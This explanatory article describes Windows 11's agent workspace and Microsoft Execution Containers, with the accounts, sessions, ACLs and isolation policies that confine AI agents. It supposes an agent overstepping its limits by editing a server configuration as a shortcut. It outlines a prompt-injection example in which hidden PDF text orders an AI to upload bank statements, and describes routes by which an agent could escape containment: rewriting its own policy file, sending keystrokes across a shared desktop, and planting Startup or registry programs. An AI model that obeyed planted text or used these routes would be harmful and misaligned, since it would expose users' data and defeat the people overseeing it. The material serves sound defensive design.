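# Isolated workspaces for AI agents built into personal computer operating systems

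## What an agent workspace is and what it should prevent

An agent workspace is a contained space in Windows 11 where an AI agent can open apps, read files and finish a task while the user does something else. The agent has its own account and desktop there. Microsoft announced the feature in October 2025 for computer-use agents, which are AI systems that operate apps as a person would, by seeing the screen, clicking and typing. The workspace contains no AI. Microsoft's support page for the feature, *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), describes it as purely a security measure for agents such as Copilot Actions, the first to use it.

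Windows has for decades let several people share a PC without reading each other's files, and the agent workspace extends that arrangement to a program. Microsoft's announcement *Securing AI agents on Windows* (16 October 2025) compares sharing a folder with an agent's account to sharing one with a relative or coworker who uses the same machine.

### One task, run two ways

Sorting a Downloads folder is a typical task for an agent, and Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) lists it among the first things to try. The person types a request of a sentence or two. The agent opens the folder, looks inside files whose names don't make their contents clear, creates subfolders and moves files into them. To do this, it needs to read and change one folder and use a few apps for opening files.

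If the agent runs as an ordinary desktop program, Windows gives it the same access as the account that started it, so it can reach far more than Downloads. It can read all of the person's files, including tax returns, medical letters, and the private keys a developer uses to log in to servers. It can open the browser, where the person is already logged in to their mail and their bank, and act on those sites as the person. Some browsers now make it hard for another program to decrypt saved passwords directly, but an agent that operates the browser can have it fill them in. The agent can also read the clipboard, which may still hold something the person copied a minute ago, and take screenshots of every open window.

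None of this requires a flaw in Windows, because Windows checks the account, and the agent is using the right one. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) says the purpose of containment is to let agents do useful work without the full authority of the user's session.

An account is the identity under which Windows runs programs. A standard account can use apps and change its own files, while an administrator account can also change the system for everybody. Windows identifies each account by a security identifier (SID), a unique value that stays the same when somebody renames the account. Every program carries the SIDs of the account it runs under and of that account's groups.

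Each file and folder has an access control list (ACL), which specifies what particular SIDs may do with it. When a program tries to open a file, Windows checks the program's SIDs against the list. The ACL on a person's profile folder, which holds their documents and app data, normally allows only that person, the system and administrators to open it, so Windows denies access to a second standard account.

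A session is one logged-on environment, with its own desktop, clipboard, input and running programs. If two family members are logged on to the same PC, each has a session, and ordinary programs in one cannot see the windows in the other. Because the agent workspace also has its own session, Windows could warn early testers that "Someone else is still using this PC" if they shut it down while Copilot Actions still had a conversation open.

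The kernel is the core of the operating system. It controls memory and hardware and checks access. All accounts and sessions on a PC share one kernel, so a program that takes control of it can bypass the separation between them. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A lower layer of software, the hypervisor, isolates it from the real computer, so an attacker who takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to break through the hypervisor.

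The agent workspace combines a standard account with a separate session, and it shares the kernel with everything else on the PC. Microsoft says it chose this design because a session is more efficient for common operations than a full virtual machine such as Windows Sandbox, which is disposable and comes with some editions of Windows.

If the agent repeats the Downloads task in a workspace, most of the list above no longer applies. The agent's SID is not on the ACL of the person's profile, so the agent cannot read the browser data stored there. It can still open a browser that is installed for all users, but the browser runs under the agent's account, without the person's logins. The person's clipboard and open windows belong to another session.

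For this task, the workspace protects logins fairly well but personal files only partly. The permission that gives access to Downloads also covers Documents, where many people keep their tax returns, as well as Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Microsoft calls these six the known folders.

### Three failures

An agent with too much access is a problem only if something goes wrong, which can happen in three very different ways.

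The agent may make a mistake while trying to do its job, without anyone intending harm. For example, it may delete a folder of scanned contracts because it took them for duplicates.

An outsider may hijack the agent by prompt injection, which means planting text in a document, web page or screen so that the agent takes it as instructions. This doesn't require changing the agent's software. One of the PDFs in Downloads might contain a line in white type telling any AI that reads it to collect the bank statements and upload them somewhere. Microsoft calls this cross-prompt injection, or XPIA, and its announcement lists data theft and malware installation as possible results.

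The agent software may also be malicious itself. For example, a person might install a file organiser that its developer designed to steal their files. An attacker can also make a legitimate product malicious by tampering with an update.

Many safeguards are part of the agent itself: its training, its instructions, a rule that it should ask before deleting. These help against mistakes and may help against injected text, but they are worthless if the agent is malicious software, because the attacker wrote them. *Microsoft Execution Containers* (Microsoft, 2026) concludes that an agent "cannot be its own security authority" and that the limits have to come from outside it. Its example is a coding agent asked to update a website. The agent may need to read the production server's configuration, and changing that configuration might be the quickest way to finish, but nobody meant to authorise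 the change. A limit enforced by the operating system blocks the change whether it came from the model's own bad idea, a planted instruction or a rogue plugin.

For that reason, the separate account and the ACLs limit the damage from all three failures but do not address the cause. They do not protect files the person has given the agent access to, which in the Downloads example include the contracts. An agent that may move files in a folder may also delete them, and the workspace allows good and bad deletions alike. The account does rule out the worst outcomes on a family PC, because it is a standard account without administrator rights. Under Microsoft's principles, an agent must never have more privileges than the person it acts for.

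The separate session helps mostly against hijacked and malicious agents. Microsoft lists three attacks that the session mitigates. One is spoofing, where a program draws a false window, such as a fake password prompt, on the person's desktop. Another is input injection, where a program sends keystrokes or clicks to somebody else's app. The third is data leaking from one session to another. The separate session also helps a little against mistakes, because a stray click by the agent cannot land in the person's half-written email.

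Supervision, by contrast, works better against mistakes than against attacks. The person can follow the agent's progress and take over at any point, and Copilot Actions may ask for approval before a sensitive step. Mistakes are often visible and sometimes slow. Attacks are harder to catch, partly because copying a folder takes seconds and partly because the workspace's appeal is that the person can look at something else.

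Code signing addresses malicious software almost exclusively. Microsoft requires agents that integrate with Windows to be signed by a trusted source, so that it can block an agent by revoking its signature once someone notices it behaving badly. Signing offers no protection against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent keeps its valid signature.

Attribution does not prevent any of these three problems, but it helps after one has occurred. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) says that everything done in the workspace appears under a distinct agent identity, which lets an investigator tell the agent's deletions from the person's.

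The workspace leaves two gaps. First, it does not stop an agent from obeying planted text. Microsoft leaves detection to its antivirus product, Defender, which it says guards against prompt injection in real time. Second, the workspace contains only what runs inside it, so a malicious organiser that starts as a normal program on the person's desktop has the person's access before any workspace exists. *Microsoft Execution Containers* partly addresses this by letting developers contain just the code that a model generates, the plugins and tools, or the entire agent. Only containing the entire agent does much about one that was hostile from the start, and the developer of a hostile agent is unlikely to choose that option.

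Microsoft says that the workspace rests on recognised security boundaries, which it will defend under its usual servicing criteria. A security boundary is a separation whose breach Microsoft treats as a vulnerability that may need a security update. A flaw that let the agent account read the person's browser data without permission should qualify. But an agent doesn't breach a boundary if it follows an instruction in a PDF and empties a folder it was allowed to change.

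### From announcement to general availability

Microsoft announced Copilot Actions in May 2025 as a web feature for tasks like booking a restaurant table or ordering groceries. On 16 October 2025, it announced that Copilot Actions would also work with files on the PC, running inside a new agent workspace. It also introduced agent accounts, a setting to turn these features on, and a way to monitor the agent and take over.

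A month later, on 17 November 2025, Microsoft began gradually releasing the new Copilot app to Windows Insiders, who sign up to test unfinished versions of Windows. The release excluded the European Economic Area. Insiders chose "Take Action" in the app, could also attach a file or folder, and waited a few moments while Copilot created a desktop. Microsoft warned that the agent might make mistakes or struggle with complicated interfaces, and asked people to watch it closely.

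On 18 November, at its Ignite conference, Microsoft said the workspace was in private preview. It also released a public preview of policies that let administrators turn the feature on or off across a company's PCs.

In the first version, turning on the setting gave agents access to the known folders. In the builds Microsoft documented on 5 December 2025, Windows by default asked for consent when an agent requested access, and it stored the answer separately for each agent. Agents use apps and system tools through servers called agent connectors, which follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to software. The same builds put these connectors inside the workspace by default. Without that change, an agent could have been confined while a tool working on its behalf was not.

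On 2 June 2026, at its Build developer conference, Microsoft announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a software layer that enforces a written policy with one of several kinds of isolation, from a restricted process upwards. One of these, session isolation, uses a separate session and a distinct account, as the agent workspace does. Microsoft did not mention the agent workspace in its June post. It also limited the first release to non-interactive sessions, whereas Copilot Actions clicks and types on a desktop, so MXC did not immediately replace what Insiders had been testing.

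MXC became generally available on Windows 11 on 7 October 2026. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, lists the agents that support it, including OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenClaw and Replit, with Anthropic's Claude Code and others to follow. Most of the best-known agents are coding tools. The list does not include the Copilot app that Insiders had used for their Downloads folders. At general availability, the policies for controlling MXC's process containers through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company PCs, were still due "soon".

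Microsoft's Ignite conference in mid-November 2026 included many announcements about agents but apparently few about the agent workspace in Windows. Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) covers Cloud PCs, which are Windows machines that run in Microsoft's data centres, for people and for agents. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 features in the conference's announcements and found 76 of them generally available, most of them for the Azure cloud service. Copilot Workspaces, one of the headline features, is a Copilot feature that could be confused with the agent workspace in Windows because of its name. Like Autopilot and Copilot Code, two other headline features, it requires Microsoft's early access programme, an extra licence or both.

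### What became of Copilot Actions

Microsoft has used the name Copilot Actions for two features. One edits text during a screen-sharing conversation with Copilot. The other, which handles long-running tasks, is the agent that used the workspace. It was available in Copilot Labs, the part of the Copilot app for experiments.

During 2026 Microsoft cut back Copilot in Windows. Windows Latest's *Microsoft is slowly phasing out Copilot from some parts of Windows 11* (2026) traces the change to a 20 March post on Windows quality by Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows. Windows Central's *Microsoft quietly scraps plans to bring Copilot to notifications and Settings* reported that the company wanted to reduce "AI bloat" after heavy criticism from users. In August Microsoft disabled Ask Copilot, a taskbar search box it had been testing, and described the removal as temporary, according to Windows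 Central's *Microsoft disables Windows 11's new "Ask Copilot" Taskbar feature*. By 21 October Microsoft was removing eight AI commands from File Explorer, though their functions stayed available elsewhere, according to Claessens's *Microsoft continue de faire le tri dans Windows 11* (2026).

Those cuts mostly removed buttons and menu entries. A separate decision about the Copilot app affected Copilot Actions. Microsoft began merging its consumer Copilot app with the one for Microsoft 365, its office suite, in mid-August 2026. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft starts merging its Copilot consumer and business apps*, reported that Microsoft would remove several consumer features starting on 18 August, including Podcasts, Group Chat and Deep Research. Windows PCs were due to get the merged app starting in mid-September, according to Office Watch's *Two Copilot Apps Become One* (2026).

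Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* confirms that the company is also retiring Copilot Labs as part of the move to the new app. Office Watch's *Microsoft Kills Copilot Podcasts and Labs* gave August 2026 as the best guess for the date. Microsoft does not seem to have said explicitly that Copilot Actions for long-running tasks has ended. It probably has, since people found it in Copilot Labs and no announcement of a new location has surfaced.

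Office Watch describes Autopilot, a successor of sorts, as a paid tier of background agents that act on a person's email, calendar and files without waiting for a prompt. The October 2026 Windows 11 Forum tutorial *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app* covers another, Copilot Cowork, which can act on the user's behalf from the merged app. Millward also reports plans for Copilot to organise local files, with the user's permission, on Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows computers with hardware for running AI models. A Microsoft agent may well sort the Downloads folder again before long, but it is unclear whether any of these products would do so inside an agent workspace.

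The workspace also appears never to have left preview. Microsoft's support page, updated on 5 December 2025, describes the setting as a preview, with more security controls to come before general availability, and there is no sign of a general release since. MXC is the part that shipped. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* now recommends a different pattern to developers of AI coding tools from the one Microsoft showed Insiders in 2025. The agent runs in the user's own session, while its tool calls and the code it executes run in containers.

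## Choosing between a restricted process, a separate session and a virtual machine

The developer of an agent has to choose one of the several kinds of isolation that MXC supports. On a Windows PC, the options are, roughly from weakest to strongest, no containment, process isolation, session isolation, a micro virtual machine (micro-VM) and the disposable Windows Sandbox. Stronger isolation usually takes longer to start and uses more memory, and it makes the files and apps the agent needs harder to reach.

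The order is rough because each option separates different things. Process isolation can restrict file access more tightly than session isolation, but it leaves the agent on the user's desktop. A micro-VM and Windows Sandbox both rely on the hypervisor and differ mainly in what can run inside them.

### No containment

An agent without containment shares the user's account, files, clipboard and desktop, and it uses no extra memory and adds no delay. This is reasonable if the agent only suggests commands and the person reads each one before running it, or if the PC is a spare that holds nothing private. Many coding tools also run partly without containment; Microsoft recommends containers only for their tool calls and generated code.

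### Process isolation

Process isolation runs the agent in the user's session and under the user's account, but without most of the account's rights. On Windows it builds on AppContainer, which Microsoft introduced with Windows 8 to confine apps from its store. *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) traces the isolation steps through the source code that Microsoft published in June 2026.

MXC registers a container name with Windows, which derives a security identifier (SID) from it. A program in the container carries both this SID and the user's, and Windows opens a file only if the file's access control list (ACL) allows both. The ACLs on the user's documents allow the user but not the container, so the program cannot read those documents. It can still read much of Windows and many installed programs, because their ACLs allow AppContainers in general. The developer can remove this shared permission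 by choosing a stricter setting. A new container has no internet access, which requires a separate right called a capability.

The program also starts with a fresh set of environment variables. Developers often keep passwords and keys for online services in these variables, and an ordinary program inherits them from the program that launched it.

Because the container shares the user's desktop, MXC has to block each way one program can interfere with another there. It puts the program in a job object, a Windows grouping whose limits apply to every process in it. The limits can stop the program from reading or writing the clipboard, sending keystrokes and clicks to other apps, changing the display settings or logging the user off. If the policy rules out a graphical interface, Windows also blocks the program's calls to the part of the kernel that handles windows. MXC starts the program suspended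 and lets it run only once these limits are in place. Older builds of Windows don't support the limit on sending keystrokes and clicks, and in the code that Holmwood read, MXC leaves that limit out on those builds and continues without it.

For files, MXC uses the strongest of three methods that the PC supports:

- The newest is a single Windows function that takes the whole policy and creates the restricted process.
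- The second passes file requests through a Windows broker, which checks them against a list of permitted paths. Microsoft's standard build in June left this method out.
- The last resort is to edit the ACLs of the real files. MXC adds an entry for the container's SID and removes it afterwards.

Windows enforces the rules in all three cases, so the program inside cannot override them. The last method changes the user's own files, but only their permissions. If MXC is killed before it removes the extra permission entry, the entry stays until MXC next starts.

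Microsoft calls process isolation fast and lightweight. That is plausible, since MXC starts an ordinary process with extra restrictions, without starting a second copy of Windows, but no benchmark seems to be public.

Process isolation suits coding agents well because they mostly read and write files and run commands, and rarely need to see a screen. An agent may run a build or tests dozens of times an hour, so a delay at each start would add up. GitHub Copilot uses process isolation for the code it generates. Antipov (2026) reports in *Microsoft посадила ИИ на короткий поводок. Windows получила цифровые клетки* that Copilot's local sandboxes became generally available on 7 October, the same day as MXC.

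A computer-use agent needs to see a screen and click on apps, but a restricted process runs in the user's session, which shows only one desktop at a time. The limits on windows and input prevent the agent from operating other apps. If the developer lifts those limits, the agent works on the same desktop where the user has email and banking open, and the agent and the user compete for one mouse pointer.

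### Session isolation

Session isolation runs the agent in its own session, under an account that Windows creates for it. The clipboard, input devices and windows are separate from the start, so MXC doesn't have to block them one by one. The agent and the user still share the kernel, the hardware, and any folders that the policy opens to the agent.

The agent's account has no access to the user's profile, personal registry settings or the secrets that Windows encrypts for the user, but it may be able to open files outside the profile. An ordinary Windows account can open anything whose ACL grants access to all logged-on users, as the ACLs of folders created directly on the C: drive normally do. Holmwood could not tell whether the agent's account is an ordinary one or something more restricted, because Microsoft had not yet released the Windows component that decides this. A process in an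 AppContainer could not open such a folder, because the folder's ACL doesn't include the container's SID. Process isolation may therefore protect a developer who keeps projects in `C:\work` better than a separate agent account does.

Windows has to create an account and start a session before the first command can run, and the session then occupies memory until it stops. This should still take less time and memory than a full virtual machine, but again there seem to be no public measurements. MXC splits the life of a session into five steps (provision, start, execute, stop and deprovision), and an app can repeat the execute step as often as it likes, so it can run many commands after a single setup. In June, session isolation was the only option that gave apps control over these steps.

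Microsoft recommends session isolation for work with many long-running processes and for automation that needs a desktop. It would suit an agent that compiles a company's reports for several hours while the user works on something else. Session isolation also lets Windows attribute the agent's activity to the agent's own account, whereas a restricted process runs under the user's account.

### Micro-VMs

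A micro-VM has its own kernel, like any virtual machine, but the system inside is very small, so it starts quickly and a PC can run many at once. Microsoft put micro-VMs on its roadmap in June, citing research that found language models were getting better at escaping from sandboxes. Microsoft recommends micro-VMs for agents that process sensitive data or run untrusted code from outside.

MXC includes two kinds of virtual machine, NanVix and Hyperlight. NanVix takes about 100 milliseconds from launch to running code and uses about 100 MB of memory, according to its documentation as cited in the personal notes *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*. It needs a saved snapshot to start this quickly, and the snapshot exists only on Windows. Hyperlight runs code in languages such as Python inside a single-purpose system image. It returns to a snapshot before each run, so nothing carries over between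 runs.

NanVix never connects its guest system to the user's folders. MXC copies the permitted files in, runs the code, and copies the writable files back when the program exits. If the run times out or the guest crashes, MXC copies nothing back, so an unfinished job leaves the originals unchanged. But copying a large code repository for every command could take much longer than the 100-millisecond start, so start time may be a poor guide to the speed of real work.

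Neither kind runs Windows desktop apps, but both suit self-contained jobs, such as analysing a folder of medical records with a script that a model has just written.

### Windows Sandbox

Windows Sandbox starts a second, empty copy of Windows with its own kernel, files, registry and desktop, and discards everything in it when the user closes it. It is the heaviest of the local options, but people can use it without MXC and watch its desktop in a window, which makes it a good place to try an unfamiliar program.

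A configuration file determines which of the user's folders appear inside the sandbox and whether they are read-only. By default, the sandbox shares the user's clipboard and internet connection, but the same file can turn both off.

MXC can also run commands in Windows Sandbox, but Holmwood found that the June preview kept one sandbox running and reused it, so the side effects of one script could carry over to the next. MXC also left the network on, because it needed a connection to the sandbox, and blocked other traffic with a firewall inside the sandbox. Code with administrator rights in the sandbox could in principle remove the firewall's rules.

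For narrower needs, MXC can run Linux tools in containers through WSL, the Linux environment built into Windows. Companies can also move an agent from the PC to a Cloud PC.

### How MXC applies a policy

An app sends MXC a request that specifies the type of container, a policy and the command to run. MXC checks the request and then starts the command in that container, as Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)* (2026) explains. If the app doesn't specify a type, MXC on Windows uses process isolation.

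The developer chooses the kind of isolation, and MXC picks the mechanism that enforces the policy on that particular PC, without assessing how dangerous the task is. The same policy line making a folder read-only may become an ACL entry for a process container, a shared folder for a session, or a set of copied files for a micro-VM.

The policy lists the file paths that the program may read, those it may also change, and those it may not access. It sets whether the program may connect to the network and, if so, to which destinations. It also controls the clipboard, the display and the use of windows.

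The app passes the policy to MXC from outside the container, so the agent cannot edit it. *Microsoft Execution Containers* treats this as central to the design because generated code must not be able to grant itself more access. A developer can accidentally defeat this protection by having the app read its policy from a file in a project folder the agent can write to. The agent can then alter the file and get wider access on the next run, so the policy file belongs somewhere the agent cannot write.

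Developers can't easily predict which files a build tool will open, so MXC has modes that help them find out. Antipov describes three: enforcement blocks whatever the policy forbids, learning also blocks it but writes each attempt to a report, and permissive allows forbidden actions but records them. The standalone MXC program also has an `--audit` option that drafts a policy from what a tool uses. This option turns the sandbox off while it monitors the tool, so it is suitable only for code that developers already trust.

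In companies, an administrator may want to set the limits instead of leaving them to each developer. Microsoft had promised Intune policies for this, and they were in private preview in November, according to *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (Nair, 2026). An administrator can mark folders as denied, read-only or read-write, for one agent or for every known agent that uses MXC. The preview covers only process isolation.

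### Updating a website without touching the server

In Microsoft's example, a coding agent that updates a website needs to read and change the site's repository (the folder that holds its source code) and run the tools that build and test the site. The policy has to allow this while keeping the server configuration read-only.

For an app written in Node.js, the request could look like this:

```
import { run } from '@microsoft/mxc-sdk/v1';

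await run({
  command: 'node C:\\work\\website\\build.js',
  filesystem: {
    readwritePaths: ['C:\\work\\website'],
    readonlyPaths: ['C:\\work\\server-config'],
  },
  network: { egress: { default: 'deny' } },
  timeoutMs: 300_000,
});
```

The format follows the version 1.0 sample in CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026), which contains `readonlyPaths` and the `egress` setting for outgoing traffic. The name `readwritePaths` comes from Microsoft's June documentation, and version 1.0 appears to keep it. Samples with `allowOutbound: false` date from the preview. The illustrative sample in Spcnet.it uses field names that match neither version, so it is not safe to copy.

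Suppose the agent decides that the quickest way to fix the site is to change one line of the server configuration, and adds that step to `build.js`. The script can read the configuration file, but when it tries to save the change, Windows returns an error because the container doesn't have permission to write to the file. The agent can report the problem or try something else, but the model's reasoning can't change the result.

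The script cannot open the user's Documents folder either, because the policy doesn't mention it. The policy denies outgoing connections, so a build that has to download a package would need an exception. The request doesn't mention the user interface, which in the June code meant that the script could not access the clipboard or inject input.

The agent can still ruin the repository, so a developer should keep a copy where the agent can't reach it. The repository may also contain a file of passwords that the agent has no reason to read. In June, a Windows policy could not exclude one file from a permitted folder, but according to the notes in *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, process containers now enforce denied paths. On some PCs, they do this by adding a temporary entry to the file's access control list.

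The rule about `C:\work\server-config` applies only if the configuration is a file on the PC. Often it is on a remote server, and the agent reaches it over the network with a password or key. As CodeReport Global points out, a sandbox can't control what a logged-in identity may change in a remote service. The developer can instead block the connection or give the agent a read-only key.

### What was stable in June and in October

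Microsoft's June documentation sorted the options into stable and experimental, and an app had to opt in to the experimental ones. The same page warned that some policies were too permissive and that nobody should yet treat any MXC profile as a security boundary, even one that used a stable option. Microsoft removed the warning on 6 October, the day before it released version 1.0.

| Option on Windows 11 | Early preview, June 2026 | Version 1.0, October 2026 |
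|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | Stable, except for the newest of its three methods | Stable |
| Session isolation | Experimental, on an Insider build only | Probably stable; visible desktop unconfirmed |
| Micro-VM (NanVix or Hyperlight) | Experimental | Experimental |
| Windows Sandbox, run through MXC | Experimental | Included, status unclear |
| Linux containers through WSL | Experimental | Included, apparently no longer experimental |

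The evidence that session isolation is stable is indirect. In June it required Windows Insider build 26300.8553, and a later preview version of Microsoft's documentation still listed it as experimental. Antipov's account of the October release and Spcnet.it both present it as a regular option on Windows 11 and describe only micro-VMs as experimental. Agreement between two secondary accounts is reasonable grounds for calling it stable, but a developer should still check Microsoft's support list for the relevant build. Process isolation has a clearer requirement, Windows 11 version 24H2 or later.

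It is even less certain that session isolation offers a visible desktop. Microsoft said in June that the first release would support only non-interactive sessions and that more would follow. Antipov writes that the agent gets its own desktop and can work with app windows, but this doesn't necessarily mean the session is interactive, because Windows can give a session a desktop that no screen displays and let apps open windows on it. An agent might be able to work that way, but a person couldn't watch it or take over. Until Microsoft confirms otherwise, it is safer to assume that version 1.0 has no desktop the user can see.

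Network filtering was incomplete in the June preview. According to Microsoft's documentation, Windows did not yet support blocking outgoing traffic or filtering it by destination. The remaining option was a proxy, an intermediary program that can check traffic sent through it. Holmwood found that MXC's code could already withhold the internet capability and create Windows Firewall rules that applied only to one container, but Microsoft evidently did not consider this ready to rely on.

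Version 1.0 lets a policy deny all outgoing connections by default and, according to Spcnet.it, allow particular destinations. CodeReport Global advises developers to test the rules on the type of container they plan to use, because enforcement varies by type. It varies even more between operating systems. On macOS, MXC rejects rules that name a host, so a policy written for Windows may not work there at all.

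Version 1.0 also made the format more dependable. Microsoft has committed to compatibility across the 1.x releases, whereas it expected the preview to change.

### Three tasks

A developer or a careful user can settle most cases with three questions, asked in this order, and a fallback:

1. Will the agent run code that nobody has reason to trust? If so, use a virtual machine.
2. Does it have to see and click on apps? If so, it needs its own desktop, in a separate session or a virtual machine.
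3. Does it need many long-running processes, or an account of its own? If so, use session isolation.
4. If none of these applies, use process isolation.

A coding agent could sort the Downloads folder by writing a script that reads the files and moves them. Microsoft presented this as a task for a computer-use agent, but the script needs no desktop, so process isolation is enough. The policy can allow access to Downloads and no other personal folder, whereas the agent workspace's permission covers all six known folders.

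An agent that enters invoices into an old accounting program needs a desktop if the program can only be used through its graphical interface. Someone should also be able to watch the agent, because it is handling the company's money. Session isolation is the natural choice if a test shows that someone can see the agent's desktop. Otherwise, a conventional virtual machine with the accounting program installed would work. Windows Sandbox would not, because the user would have to reinstall the program every time.

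The third task is to convert old photos with a script that the agent found on an unfamiliar website. The script could do anything, so it should run in a virtual machine with copies of the photos and no internet connection. MXC's micro-VMs would start faster, but they are still experimental, so Windows Sandbox is the better choice for now. The user can copy the converted photos out and then close the sandbox, which deletes everything in it, including the script.

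## How Windows gives an agent its own account and session

MXC's session isolation and the 2025 agent workspace both give an agent its own account and session. Microsoft does not appear to have said whether the two share any code, so details of one may not apply to the other.

MXC is easier to examine because its source code is public, and Holmwood traced a session through the June version from start to finish. The October release changed the tools developers use to call MXC, but the notes in *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* still describe the same life cycle. The outline is therefore probably current, though some names may have changed.

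### The life of a session

Suppose a reporting app needs an agent to combine a year of sales spreadsheets, which the user keeps in a Sales folder inside Documents. The app can't simply create an account for the agent, because that takes administrator rights. Instead it asks MXC, which passes the request to a Windows component through the interface `IsoSessionOps`. If the PC doesn't have that component, or the feature is off, the request fails with a "service unavailable" error. Otherwise the job goes through seven steps:

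1. Register the app (`RegisterApp`). Windows records which app is asking. Registering twice does no harm, and no account or session exists yet.
2. Create the agent's user (`AddUserAsync`). Windows creates an account and chooses its name. MXC uses the name only in its logs and refers to the account by an ID in later calls. The account's SID is new, so no ACL on the PC mentions it, and the agent can open only what Windows opens to whole groups of accounts.
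3. Share folders (`ShareFolderBatchAsync`). Windows adds the agent's SID to the ACL of the Sales folder and of everything inside it. This changes the permissions on the user's files but not their contents.
4. Start the session (`StartSessionAsync`). Windows starts a session for the agent's account, with a desktop and clipboard separate from the user's.
5. Run the program (`RunProcessWithOptionsAsync`). Windows starts the command under the agent's account. MXC passes text between the program and the app across the two sessions, and waits for the program to exit.
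6. Stop the session (`StopSessionAsync`). The agent's programs end and Windows frees the memory. The account still exists, and any spreadsheet the agent changed stays changed.
7. Remove the user (`RemoveUserAsync`). Windows deletes the account. The next job gets a new account with a new SID, so it doesn't inherit permissions that the user gave the old one.

MXC deliberately leaves the registration in place because all of an app's sessions share it. Windows has a call that cancels the registration, `UnregisterAppAsync`, but if the reporting app had two agents working and made this call when the first one finished, the second would lose its session before finishing.

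An app can also ask MXC to go through the whole cycle for a single command. Each command then needs a new account and session, and nothing the agent saved in its own folders should carry over to the next. An app that keeps the session open avoids the repeated setup, and later commands can use files and tools that earlier ones left in the agent's profile. But if a planted instruction makes the agent save a malicious script there, the script will still be there when later commands run.

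It is less clear how long an account lasts in the 2025 workspace. Microsoft's October 2025 announcement said that Windows creates agent accounts only after the user enables the workspace. Microsoft's support page says that each agent has its own account but doesn't say whether the agent keeps that account between conversations.

### What the separate account withholds

In session isolation, MXC does very little to confine the program. The code that Holmwood read sets a working folder, a time limit, environment variables and the channels for text, then runs the program with whatever rights Windows gives the account. Holmwood concludes that the account itself is the boundary. Windows treats the agent as a different user, so it denies the agent access to the original user's profile, personal registry settings, encrypted secrets and login token.

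The ACL on the user's profile keeps the agent out, apart from any folders the user has shared. Agent accounts in the 2025 workspace also have their own folders under `C:\Users`, and on an ordinary PC a standard user can't open another account's profile, so the user may not be able to open a report that the agent saves in its own Documents folder. The agent should save the report in a shared folder or send it back to the app as text.

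The registry is the database where Windows and many apps keep their settings. One part of it, `HKEY_CURRENT_USER`, is different for each account, and Windows stores it in a file in that account's profile. It can contain the names of recently opened documents and the addresses of servers the user connects to. Letting the agent change these settings would be worse than letting it read them, because the registry also lists programs that Windows starts whenever the user signs in. The agent could add a program of its choice to that list, and Windows would later run it with all of the user's access.

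Many apps protect passwords with the Data Protection API (DPAPI), a Windows service that encrypts data for one account. An app sends DPAPI a password and gets back an encrypted version that it can store in an ordinary file. Any program running under the same account can normally use DPAPI to decrypt it, so the encryption doesn't protect the password from an agent that runs as the user. An agent with its own account has different keys, so if the user accidentally copies a file of encrypted passwords into the Sales folder, the agent can read the file but can't use DPAPI to decrypt the passwords.

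The login token is the record that Windows creates when somebody logs on. It holds the account's special rights and the SIDs that Windows checks against ACLs. It also lets programs use the account's login on other computers, so an office employee can open a folder on the company's file server without typing a password again. An agent with the employee's token could open the same folder, but the agent's own token is for a local account, which the file server would not normally accept.

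Running the agent in its own account and session does not protect secrets that the app itself passes to it. In session isolation, the app supplies the environment variables, so if the reporting app includes a database password among them, the agent has that password.

### What the separate session withholds

Windows sets permissions on a desktop as a whole, not on individual windows, so one program can take a screenshot of another program's window, read its text, and send it clicks and keystrokes. Screen readers for blind people and computer-use agents depend on this access. It also lets an agent on the user's desktop read and control the user's email program.

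A separate session gives the agent a different desktop. Window messages, which carry clicks and keystrokes between programs, can't cross from one desktop to another. According to Microsoft's June 2026 post, sessions separate the agent from the user's interactive desktop, clipboard, interface and input devices. Antipov gives much the same list for the October release.

An agent without access to the user's desktop can't take a screenshot of a bank statement that is open on the screen. It also can't read the user's clipboard. People often copy passwords there from a password manager, and the agent could not find those passwords in any file. Keyboard and mouse input goes to the session the user is looking at, so an agent in another session can't record a password as the user types it, though any ordinary program on the user's desktop could.

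The user's programs can't reach into the agent's session in this way either. A stray click by the user won't land in a form the agent is filling in, and malicious software on the user's desktop can't type into the agent's windows.

Microsoft was using sessions for protection long before AI agents. Windows services are background programs, and many have far more rights than the user. In older versions of Windows, they ran in the same session as the first person to log on, and some opened windows on that person's desktop. An ordinary program could send such a window a specially crafted message and take over the service. To stop this, Microsoft moved services to their own session in Windows Vista. Agent sessions therefore rely on an old and widely used part of Windows, although the component that creates them is new.

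### Why the agent needs both

If an agent had only a separate account or only a separate session, it could get around the limit indirectly.

The long-standing Windows command "Run as different user" opens a program under a second account on the current desktop, without creating a second session. Windows would stop an agent started this way from opening a tax return in the user's Documents folder. But the agent could send keystrokes to the user's File Explorer window, which is on the same desktop, to copy the tax return to the Public folder, which every account can read. File Explorer would make the copy because it runs under the user's account. Windows stops programs from sending input to more privileged ones, but File Explorer normally runs at the same privilege level as ordinary programs. The agent could also read the clipboard and take screenshots directly.

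Some Windows servers let one person log on twice and have two desktops. If the agent used the user's account in a separate session like this, it would not see the user's windows or clipboard. But it could open the tax return directly, because Windows checks the account and not the session, and it could have Windows decrypt the user's saved passwords.

The agent could also reach the user's desktop the next time the user signed in. Windows runs whatever is in the Startup folder of the user's profile at sign-in, so the agent could put a small program there. That program would start on the user's own desktop, where it could take screenshots and read the clipboard.

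An agent with its own account and session can't send keystrokes to the user's File Explorer, which runs in a different session, or save a program in the user's Startup folder, which belongs to a different account.

### What the agent can still reach

Windows normally runs agent connectors in a separate session under an agent account. According to Microsoft's documentation, these contained connectors can still connect to the internet, read and change the agent account's own files and registry settings, and run programs in the agent's session. With the user's consent, they can also open certain personal files. This list covers connectors in a preview, but the limits come from the account and the session, so an agent running the same way should have roughly the same access. Microsoft's support page for the 2025 workspace also lists access to apps available to all users and to folders open to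 all authenticated users, meaning everyone who has logged on with an account.

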